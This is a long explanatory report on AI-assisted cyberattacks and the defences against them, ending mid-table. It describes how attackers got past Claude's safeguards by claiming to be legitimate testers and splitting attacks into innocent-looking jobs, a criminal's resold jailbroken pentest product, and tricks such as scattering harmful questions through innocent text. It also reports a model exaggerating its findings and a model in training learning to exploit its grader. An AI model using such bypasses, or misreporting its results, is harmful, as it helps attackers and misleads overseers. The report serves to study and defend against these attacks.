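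The hackers connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. Their software also split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and no instance had the context needed to tell what the jobs were for.

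Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. In one of Anthropic's examples, one to four hours of work by Claude needed two to ten minutes of human attention. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

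The pretext worked long enough for the attackers to launch the campaign, but the amount of activity eventually led to their detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and notified the authorities and affected organisations. It later improved its classifiers for cyber misuse.

Almost everything known about Claude's part in the campaign comes from Anthropic, which had the records of the conversations. The company does not name the victims or explain why it attributes the attacks to China. It also leaves out technical indicators, such as the hackers' network addresses, that other security teams could have used to look for the same group and test Anthropic's account. It bases the 80% to 90% estimate on the speed, number and pattern of requests, but does not give the calculation.

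Anthropic calls the role play "the key" to getting Claude's help, but its evidence doesn't show how much difference the false claim made. The hackers also split the work into separate tasks, and Claude may have helped mainly because each one looked harmless. Anthropic gives no figures for how often Claude refused with or without the false claim. In controlled experiments, claims of authority have made models more helpful in some cases and less helpful in others.

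### A resold key for four dollars

A single criminal can use the same pretext. Mascellino (2026) reports research by the security company Cato Networks on a Russian-speaking criminal who calls himself Trim, in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*. On 31 March 2026, Trim posted six methods for getting past Claude's safeguards on a Russian-language forum. In one, the attacker poses as a legitimate auditor before making a malicious request.

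By 21 June, Trim was advertising AI Pentest Checker, a product built on these methods that combined Claude Opus 4.8 with a second model, GLM-5, and 14 conventional scanning tools. He promised a report on a website's weaknesses in under ten minutes. He had claimed that another of his methods worked 90% of the time, but that figure is a criminal's own claim about something he later sold. Mascellino does not mention any victims, so the case does not show that the product worked as advertised.

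Trim said he had bought his Claude API key for $4 from a reseller on Telegram. An API key is a string that a program sends with each request to identify the account, and anyone who has the string can use it. Anthropic would have learned nothing about Trim by checking the original customer's identity. He also offered access keys for his own product to 50 testers, so the activity on one account could have come from dozens of people Anthropic had never dealt with.

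Banning that account would have cost Trim little more than another $4. He also recommended other models for cases where Claude refused, so even perfect safeguards on Claude would have stopped only part of his work.

### Why providers check the person

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" and who may want to fix them or to attack a system. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of its most capable cyber models. Both companies now restrict what most users can do and relax the restrictions for people and organisations they have verified.

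The rule for acting on uncertain claims, p > H / (B + H), shows why this can make sense. Suppose help is worth £1,000 to a real professional and helping an impostor does £1 million of damage. The provider should then help only if a claim is at least 99.9% likely to be true. If 100 of every 10,000 people who ask are impostors, each claim is only 99% likely to be true, so the provider should refuse everyone. Now suppose the provider can run a check that stops 95% of impostors and wrongly rejects 5% of professionals.

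| Policy | Professionals helped | Impostors helped | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help everyone | 9,900 | 100 | −£90.1 million |
| Help nobody | 0 | 0 | £0 |
| Help those who pass the check | 9,405 | 5 | +£4.4 million |

About 99.95% of the people who pass the check are telling the truth, which is enough to justify helping them. But if ten impostors got through instead of five, the provider would do better to help nobody.

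### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic merged two schemes into an expanded Cyber Verification Program. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, one had given organisations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos, the company's most capable models for cyber work. The other had reduced the safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet for vetted security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the company's generally available models block most cyber work but still allow tasks such as code review.

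The table shows the main rules for each tier, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks | Organisations | 75 |
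| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 |

Applicants for Defense Access verify their identity or business, describe their security work and state that they have certain security controls. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access requires evidence of the applicant's profession. An established testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a client reference or redacted document from recent work.

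Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register. It usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. An impostor who can write a convincing prompt can also write a convincing profile, but to appear in a register he would have to join or deceive the organisation that keeps it.

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits using the models for extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data. It also prohibits any request with "stated malicious intent", but that rule won't stop anyone who lies about their purpose.

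### What the 50 trials measured

Anthropic tested the safeguards with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of hacking operations with several stages. The model had five attempts at each of ten challenges, or 50 trials, under each of three settings. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports these results:

- **No program access:** The safeguards blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt.
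- **Defense Access:** The safeguards blocked 46 trials at some point, and the other four succeeded.
- **Red Team Access:** The safeguards blocked nothing, and the model completed 34 trials.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that the model's success rate with no safeguards, which represents Specialized Access, was 67.6%. The Red Team rate was 68%, so on this benchmark the Red Team safeguards did not noticeably reduce what the model could do. (No whole number of successes in 50 trials gives 67.6%, so the comparison figure must come from a different number of trials or a different way of scoring.)

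The differences between the tiers are too large to be chance, but the individual rates are less certain. Even if the trials were independent, zero successes in 50 trials would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. Five attempts at the same challenge are probably not independent, and all four successes under Defense Access could have come from one challenge that the safeguards handled badly.

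According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic says the results give it confidence that it can share these capabilities safely with more defenders. The results partly support that claim, since they show that an ordinary account is of little use for openly carrying out a long attack and that Defense Access stops most such attacks. But they don't measure how often Anthropic gives an account to the wrong person. An impostor with Red Team Access would have nearly all of the model's hacking ability, so preventing misuse at that tier depends mostly on verifying applicants.

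The trials also used the benchmark's own challenges. Blocking an obvious hacking challenge at the first prompt doesn't show that the safeguards would detect the harmless-looking jobs that GTG-1002 split its attacks into. Anthropic still lets ordinary users look for vulnerabilities in source code they own, and a model cannot determine from the code who owns it.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

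OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. In April, it added tiers and a model trained to be more permissive about security work. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that OpenAI introduced two tiers, Blue and Red, in August. Blue is for defensive work, while Red includes attacks on systems the customer is authorised to test. The company now calls the scheme Daybreak Access.

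OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the level of access changed the answers in May, before the tiers had their current names. When a user asked for a working demonstration of a published software vulnerability, the standard model refused and offered safer help, such as a program to check whether a system was vulnerable. The same model with Trusted Access wrote the demonstration but refused to run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, ran it and took control of a test server.

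With Trusted Access, OpenAI relaxes its restrictions on tasks such as analysing malware and checking that a fix works. It still blocks theft of login details, deployment of malware and attacks on other people's systems. Even for approved users, the software may block a request, send it to a different model or slow it down.

The most capable model is not always available with fewer restrictions. By November, OpenAI was reducing refusals for Blue users on two GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, but reduced refusals on Astra required Red access. The company said it was working to extend them to Blue users.

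### Identity and age checks

OpenAI and Anthropic have similar identity checks for individual applicants, but OpenAI asks for more account security. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI's identity check combines a government ID with know-your-customer checks, which banks also use to verify customers' identities.

| Check | Anthropic | OpenAI |
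|---|---|---|
| Individual's identity | Physical government photo ID, and possibly a live selfie | Government ID and know-your-customer checks |
| Individual's age | The program page gives no age limit | Refuses applicants whose ID check shows they are under 18 |
| Individual's login | Multi-factor authentication, which must resist phishing from 15 December 2026 | At least one physical security key |
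| Organisation | Legal name, address and registration number, with more evidence for higher tiers | A separate application process |

These checks establish a name and a date of birth, but not that someone works in security, and a criminal can have a genuine passport. OpenAI also asks applicants about their professional use of the model. For Defense Access, Anthropic relies on fairly thin evidence, since individuals mainly describe their own work, although Help Net Security reports that the company is looking for researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities.

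Checking an organisation can leave its individual users unverified. An analyst named Litan told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI's ID check for API users verified the organisation and not each individual user. Anthropic's current program has a similar limitation, because it verifies the organisation and the person who applies, then relies on the organisation to choose suitable users. For the higher tiers, the organisation must state that it runs background checks on those users.

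### Stolen, shared and resold accounts

Stricter checks on new applicants make already approved accounts more valuable to attackers. OpenAI's main defense against account theft is the physical security key, which contains a private key that nobody can copy or back up to another device. An article on the website of the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard for these keys, points out that a phishing email cannot steal one. That article and Biometric Update both gave 1 September 2026 as the deadline for individual members, but OpenAI's later help page gives existing members until 1 October.

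OpenAI has also blocked the method the Instagram hackers used. Its support staff cannot reset the password on a protected account or change its login methods, so an impostor would gain nothing by persuading them. An owner who has lost their security keys can use a recovery key they saved earlier, but has to wait 48 hours. If they have lost the recovery key too, they may lose the account permanently.

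Anthropic limits how long a stolen API key remains useful. Until 15 December 2026, Defense Access required users to replace keys at least every seven days. A reseller could have sold a key, but the buyer would have needed a new one every week. After that date, Defense Access excludes API keys. In Anthropic's own developer console, the two higher tiers don't allow them. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity to get temporary access.

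Sharing is harder to prevent, because the authorised user may cooperate. A tester can lend a colleague both his laptop and his security key. Anthropic limits the number of users in the higher tiers, and an organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in every workspace until it removes the extra people. If each user has the same 1% yearly chance of leaking access as the 200 employees who shared a key, the chance of at least one leak is

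1 − 0.99⁷⁵ ≈ 53% for 75 users, and 1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 22% for 25.

Defense Access has no default limit, and on Anthropic's Team plan it applies to every user in the organisation, including those who do no security work.

Both companies also restrict how customers can pass on their access. Anthropic prohibits customers from using their access to serve clients without separate approval. In an approved managed service, only the firm's own staff operate Claude, and the client receives the finished work. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let a firm's customers write their own prompts. A legitimate firm that wants to keep its access will probably follow these rules, but a criminal such as Trim would ignore them, so Anthropic would have to detect the resale from the account's activity. OpenAI adds a technical barrier for its GPT-6 Cyber model by accepting requests only from approved network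 addresses. Someone who bought a stolen login would also need to send requests through the real customer's network.

### Misuse by people who pass the checks

A verified tester can still attack a system without permission, because identity checks authenticate the person, while authorisation to attack a particular system changes with every job. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirmation is a promise about future work, and the program's published rules don't require the teams to show Anthropic the approval before each test.

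OpenAI's demonstration has the same weakness. The user asked GPT-5.5-Cyber to attack a web address, and nothing in the printed request showed who owned it. OpenAI acknowledges that broader access will require more confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether the work is authorised. It also says in *Request Daybreak Access* that its identity checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work in combination with its other safeguards.

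Both companies respond mainly with monitoring. Anthropic stores the conversations of most program members, has people review warnings from its software, and can narrow or withdraw access at any time. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), drawing on a CyberScoop report, describes extra monitoring for GPT-6 Cyber and more frequent check-ins from the model to OpenAI when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

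Monitoring can be more effective when the provider knows who the customer is. Trim could replace a banned account for a few dollars, but a tester who loses verified access cannot easily get it back under another name, and the provider can identify the tester to the police. This deters people who have a career to protect. It would have less effect on a government-backed group like GTG-1002, which might be able to apply through a real company.

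An October version of the program page shows that Anthropic has considered this risk. When reviewing applications, the company weighs the legal environment an organisation works in, whether someone could divert the capabilities, and whether someone could compel the organisation to provide access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These criteria may keep out some front companies, but they depend on Anthropic's judgement about countries and clients, and an honest firm may be unable to change its country or its clients.

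A verified user can also do harm by accident. Security work involves reading material that attackers wrote, such as malware and hostile web pages, and any prompt injection in that material reaches a model whose safeguards are already reduced. The same risk applies to a keyed model that its user has unlocked.

### Privacy

LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), a French news report, describes Anthropic's program as an exchange in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for using Claude without its filters. The resulting records may describe a client's weaknesses before the client has fixed them, so a leak from the provider could help the attackers the program is supposed to keep out. Individual applicants must also submit identity documents.

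Anthropic replies that it needs to keep data to detect misuse. The GTG-1002 case supports this, since investigators had to analyse an enormous amount of data to work out what the group had done. The company plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, through a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. In the meantime, organisations that are already exempt from data retention for its Fable or Mythos models can use the program without data retention. This protects their clients, but leaves Anthropic with less evidence if one of these organisations misuses its access.

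CyberScoop reports that OpenAI has told customers they can still opt out of having their Daybreak activity used to train models. Opting out does not stop the company from monitoring that activity. Both companies' privacy options for data storage are mainly for organisations, so independent researchers have less choice.

### Researchers who are left out

Anthropic does not let individuals apply for Red Team Access, however good their record. A researcher who works alone can analyse malware and confirm vulnerabilities under Defense Access, but has to join or set up an organisation to get the model's help with a full penetration test. A new firm must wait until it has been registered for a year, unless it has one of the stronger credentials. Daybreak is not available in every region, and individual members need a paid plan and a physical security key.

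Some eligible applicants still fail the checks. In an earlier version of its help page, Anthropic said it expected to reject some eligible applications by mistake and to block some legitimate work by approved users. OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue accounts after correcting a technical problem in its verification process. It apologised and invited the owners to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. Its support staff cannot overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

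Such mistakes can outnumber the impostors that a check stops. In the example of 10,000 applicants, a check that was right 95% of the time rejected 95 impostors and 495 professionals, so about five out of six rejections were wrong. The provider still benefited overall because each impostor would have done so much damage, but the rejected professionals were worse off.

The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. This is a serious objection, because identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic don't affect a model that an attacker runs on his own computer. How much it matters depends on how far those models lag behind the restricted ones. The checks deny attackers something valuable if the gap is large, but mostly slow down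 honest researchers if it is small.

Both companies have responded by widening access. Anthropic lets applicants use a lower tier they qualify for while they wait for a decision on a higher one, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days with better evidence. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. The money may help a hospital or water company that could not otherwise afford these tools, but it does not help a researcher who lives in an excluded region or cannot pass the identity check.

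## Tests of defences built into the model

Identity checks control who may use a model, but they don't protect it from an outsider's email that it reads during a verified user's session. Developers therefore also try to make the model itself harder to fool. Some train it to rank instructions by source, and others change the network so that every token is marked with its source. Other defences assess the content of a request or answer, regardless of who is asking.

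### Training on conflicting instructions

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues used their ranking of sources to generate training conversations in which a lower-ranked instruction either fitted the higher-ranked ones or conflicted with them. They trained GPT-3.5 to follow the compatible instructions and ignore the rest. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes this as the first training-based response to prompt injection. The 2024 data covered three levels of authority, while the newer method uses five and penalises a model more for breaking the highest-ranked rules.

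OpenAI followed the 2024 work with a dataset, described in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026). The paper explains why such training often goes wrong. A model may fail because the task is hard rather than because it obeyed the wrong person. If another model marks the answers, the model in training can learn to exploit the marker's mistakes. It can also learn a shortcut, such as refusing whenever a password comes up.

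Each IH-Challenge task has a simple rule in a high-ranked message, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program that checks whether the answer obeys it. A second model, with no safety training, writes the lower-ranked message. It tries an attack on the model in training, checks whether it worked, and revises it within a fixed number of attempts. The model in training earns a reward when the program confirms that it obeyed the rule. The attacks get harder as that model improves, because they are always tested on its latest version. In some tasks the request only looks forbidden, and refusing it counts as a failure.

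Guo and colleagues define the behaviour they want precisely. Let Bᵢ₋₁ be the set of responses that the higher-ranked roles allow, and let Cᵢ be the set that the next role's instructions allow. The roles run from system to developer, user and tool, and at each step

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

If a user asks for Spanish, the model chooses among the Spanish responses that the firm allows, but a request for the PIN has no effect because it conflicts with the system message. Read literally, the rule also lets an outsider's email add an instruction that nobody has forbidden, such as a request to send the outsider a copy of the summary. Wallace and colleagues had ruled this out by treating unrelated instructions as conflicts.

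The table shows some results for GPT-5 mini before and after training on IH-Challenge.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average resistance across 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resistance to OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections | 44% | 100% |
| Resistance on CyberSecEval 2, a public test | 88% | 91% |
| Unsafe behaviour with a safety policy in the prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Score on harmless requests that resemble Tensor Trust attacks | 91% | 90% |
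| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |

The trained model also resisted more attacks that forge a system message giving the attacker authority, although it was not trained on attacks made with that method. Its resistance in conflicts between the system and the developer stayed at 86%. The training adds no computation when the model runs, but chat answers became slightly worse. When Guo and colleagues left out the tasks that punish needless refusals, average resistance rose a little further, to 95.7%, but a measure of helpfulness fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

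More recently, researchers have looked for easier ways to produce training data. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two conflicting text-processing instructions and runs a small program for each, which produces the right and wrong answers automatically.

### StruQ and SecAlign

StruQ and SecAlign address a narrower problem: an application with one trusted instruction and a block of untrusted data. Both put special markers around the two parts and remove any copies of those markers from within the data, so an attacker cannot insert them. They then fine-tune the model to ignore any instruction inside the data block.

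*May I have your Attention?* (2025) explains that StruQ trains directly on examples that contain attacks, whereas SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation, the method behind SudoLM's key. *SecAlign* (2024) builds each preference pair from an ordinary example, such as a request for a program that tests whether a number is prime, by adding an unrelated instruction to the data, such as a question about dinosaurs. The preferred response writes the program, and the rejected one answers the question about dinosaurs. About 90% of the examples insert the extra instruction plainly, while the rest also imitate the markers. Software can build every pair by joining pieces of existing text, so nobody has to label them.

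Both methods cut the success rate of hand-written attacks to nearly zero. SecAlign did the same for attacks from GCG, a program that searches for strings of tokens that make a model misbehave. But *May I have your Attention?* later broke fine-tuned defences of this type with attacks designed around the models' architecture.

### Marking the source of every token

A model trained not to obey certain words must identify them from a marker that may be thousands of tokens back. An alternative is to attach the source to each word. An ordinary model looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents it, and the word "delete" gets the same embedding whether the manager typed it or it came from an outsider's email.

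Role embeddings change those numbers according to the source. One version, called ISE, adds a list of learned numbers that depends on the role. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embedding instead. Their method splits the numbers into pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees if the token belongs to the data:

(a, b) becomes (−b, a).

The rotation leaves the numbers for instructions unchanged. It is not learned, so it adds no parameters. The software applies it to everything from an untrusted source, and an attacker cannot undo it by typing a convincing marker. Developers can add it to an existing model, then fine-tune the model to interpret it.

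Zverev and colleagues tested ASIDE on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, mostly with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned every version on the same 51,800 ordinary examples, which contained no attacks. The standard versions also had markers around the data and a prompt explaining which part was which, so ASIDE was compared with a reasonable defence. These are the average attack success rates for indirect prompt injection.

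| Test | Standard model | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ attacks, familiar setting | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ attacks, unfamiliar setting | 45% | 36% |

ISE improved on the standard models by two points at most. ASIDE models answered ordinary requests about as well as the standard models, except that the Mistral version scored lower on one of two measures.

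The remaining attacks succeeded even though every untrusted token was marked correctly. Marking the source of an instruction doesn't stop a model from following it, and the fine-tuning data contained no examples of refusing. Training ASIDE on SecAlign's pairs might stop more attacks.

The tests also covered only single exchanges with one instruction and one block of data. The office assistant would need separate marks for the firm, the user and the inbox over a long conversation, which Zverev and colleagues leave to future work. Related papers, including work on role embeddings, wider spacing between messages and separate streams for each role, report better resistance to injection. Edelman and colleagues note that none of them tested forged special tokens, the attack that such designs should be best at stopping.

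### Classifiers that ignore who is asking

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen text for harmful content without trying to identify who wrote it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how developers write a list of harmful and permissible kinds of content, called a constitution (a separate document from *Claude's Constitution*), and use it to generate training examples for two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the model's answer as it appears and can cut it off.

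Testers mainly look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets answers to most questions in a dangerous field. Anthropic's tests cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Posing as a vaccine researcher does not help someone get past a classifier that blocks the answer for everyone.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version of the classifiers added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Further testing showed that attackers could get past it by scattering a harmful question through innocent text, or by getting the model to answer in a disguised form that made sense only alongside the question. Two of these tricks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2%, one to 49% and the other to 32.3%. An attacker who got past the classifiers might therefore get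 bad advice, although a better disguise could reduce accuracy less.

Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run, so they added cheaper screening. In the final system, a linear probe screens everything at almost no extra cost. It averages its score over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word does not block an answer. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then uses

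final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

To compare the versions, Anthropic paid people to attack them and try to get answers to eight questions. The table shows the number of "high-risk" attacks, in which the model answered more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
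|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

If the rebuilt design added 23% to computation, as the original did, the final design adds less than 1%. The refusal rate improved less than it first appears, because the rebuilt 2025 design refused 0.073% of traffic, not 0.38%. These figures include requests that deserved refusal, so the rate of mistaken refusals must be lower still.

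The gain in robustness is less certain. At the rate for the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 high-risk attacks, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The systems also protected different Claude models. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of attempts. The paid testers also found none for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside that program did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

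Anthropic now relies on classifiers of this general kind to release one model in two forms. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) explains that Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while verified organisations can apply for Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. When Fable blocks a request, an older Claude model answers it instead.

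Anthropic says that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, most of the requests that Fable 5.2 no longer blocks were probably harmless, and Fable 5.1 was turning away many honest users. The company has sometimes accepted such mistakes deliberately. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) describes a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while the company works to reduce false alarms.

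A classifier of this kind cannot protect a personnel file, because the right answer there depends on who is asking.

### Probes that look for injected instructions

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes injection probes, which inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag anything that resembles an injected instruction. Some products combine these probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, a setup called auto mode. An attack then has to get past both the probes that check incoming text and the classifier that checks the model's actions.

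The table gives the results for Opus 5 and its predecessor when both reasoned before acting. The safeguards were the probes alone in the coding and computer-use tests, and the whole of auto mode in the browser test. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario in the first two tests and ten in the browser test.

| Setting | Model | Successful attempts, without → with safeguards | Scenarios beaten at least once |
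|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 23 → 15 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 13 → 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% → 5.11% | 7 → 8 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% → 0.25% | 1 → 1 of 14 |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% → 0.08% | 81 → 1 of 129 |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 3.70% → 0% | 11 → 0 of 129 |

In coding, the new model reduced successful attempts more than the probes did. Moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 cut them by a factor of about 12, and adding probes to Opus 5 cut them by a further factor of three. The probes were less useful on Claude Mythos 5, where the success rate fell only from 0.45% to 0.41% and attempts succeeded in 11 coding scenarios, up from 8. Resistance in one setting may also not carry over to another. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 was slightly more robust than Opus 5 in coding, but 29.7% of attempts against it in the browser succeeded.

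Auto mode's perfect result in the browser is impressive, but 129 scenarios cannot prove that attacks never succeed. If each scenario counts as one independent test, an attacker might still be able to succeed in about 2% of scenarios. Anthropic does not report a false alarm rate or the amount of computing required with these results. A firm would need both, since a probe that flags ordinary emails containing requests would make the office assistant useless for reading an inbox.

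The Opus 5.5 card reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. But it warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In tests of agents without the usual safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. A model that refuses less would be more likely to obey an outsider who passed as the user.

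### Why fixed sets of attacks overstate protection

The simplest way to test a defence is to run a collection of known attacks and report the average success rate, but a real attacker needs only one attack that works. If a defence always stops 99 of 100 known attacks and always fails against the last one, the average success rate is 1%, but anyone who finds that attack gets in on every attempt. An adaptive attacker searches for it and can also write attacks that are not in the collection.

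Known attacks also become less useful as tests once developers have trained against them. Anthropic retired one public benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. The replacement, from the security company Gray Swan and several partners, contains 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on many models. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This set is also fixed, so it compares models on existing attacks and provides little evidence of how they would handle new ones.

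Guo and colleagues got very different results from the two kinds of test. Their trained model resisted every attack in OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections. They then paid 127 people to attack the IH-Challenge tasks and refine their attempts. Those who succeeded against a given task and system usually shared a $510 bounty. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks against the original GPT-5 mini and 11.7% against the trained version. The tasks differed from those in the fixed set, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the trained model's perfect score on the fixed set did not mean that it was safe from determined people. Guo and colleagues also trained another model to attack the finished one, and the attacking model's success rate started low and climbed steadily.

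A fixed test can also make a defence look weaker than it is. Guo and colleagues added a second call to the model to check each answer. In the fixed tests, this did little for the trained model and reduced its general performance. Against paid human attackers, the check lowered the success rate from 11.7% to 7.1%, and it also slowed the model trained to attack. The difference for the human attackers could be chance, since each group had only about 270 tasks. Still, a developer who had looked only at the fixed tests would probably have dropped the check.

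Attack success rates also depend on the setting and the number of attempts, and are hard to interpret without both. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted every attempt.

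*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences it examined.

Tests that developers call adaptive vary in how much the attacker can adapt. For the Opus 5 coding results, Gray Swan's tool had been refined on the same scenarios, but against earlier models. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 and its probes might do better. However, Anthropic points out that real attackers seldom know the exact setting in advance and are easier to catch when they try repeatedly.

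### How much to rely on the model

The case for continuing this work is that the defences have improved quickly and most cost little to run. An attacker who once needed a single email may now need hundreds of attempts. Better training may also help where a permission check cannot, as when a CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. Classifiers can restrict access to dangerous knowledge in a model's weights.

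Relying on defences built into the model is risky even if they rarely fail, because one injected instruction on a public web page can reach every agent that reads it. If 100,000 assistants read it and 0.2% of them obey, the attacker controls 200 without needing to know in advance which ones will fail. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls the browser result a big deal, but also cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

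Low attack rates may also reflect models' caution more than their ability to tell who is speaking. The Gray Swan benchmark tests requests for harmful and irreversible actions, such as destroying data, which a model may refuse from anyone. An outsider's request that the office assistant forward a routine document looks harmless. The test in which Edelman and colleagues fooled Opus 5 with ordinary tasks may therefore better indicate how likely the outsider is to succeed, although the model was tested without probes and without the filters that many products use.

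Hierarchy training can even make a mistake elsewhere in the system more serious. As He and colleagues point out, a model trained to trust privileged roles gives more influence to any text labelled as privileged. Ordinary chat data strengthens this tendency, because the model's replies in it almost always follow the instructions in the system message. If the surrounding software passes an outsider's words to the model as a user message, a well-trained model will obey them more readily than a badly trained one.

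None of these defences can detect whether the employee who claims to be the new head of personnel is lying. ASIDE would mark her words the same way as her manager's, and a probe that inspects tool results would have nothing to flag.

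## Tests of permissions enforced outside the model

When a firm enforces permissions outside the model, the model may request an action, but a separate program decides whether to carry it out. That program uses an identity the firm established outside the conversation, normally through a login. An employee who falsely claims to be the new head of personnel may fool the model, but her claim doesn't change which files she can access.

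OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there. When a manager's request includes text from an outsider's email, the program that enforces permissions outside the model also has to track which parts came from the manager and which came from the email, so that instructions in the email are not carried out with the manager's rights.

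### How CaMeL handles a request

Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, builds on his earlier proposal to use two models. In that proposal, a privileged model plans the work without ever reading untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that cannot call tools. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program. An interpreter runs the program line by line and labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it.

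Suppose the manager asks the office assistant to find the payroll contractor's address in her latest email and send her a new employee's start date. The privileged model sees only this request and a description of the tools. It writes a plan with five steps:

| Step | Action | Label on the result |
|---|---|---|
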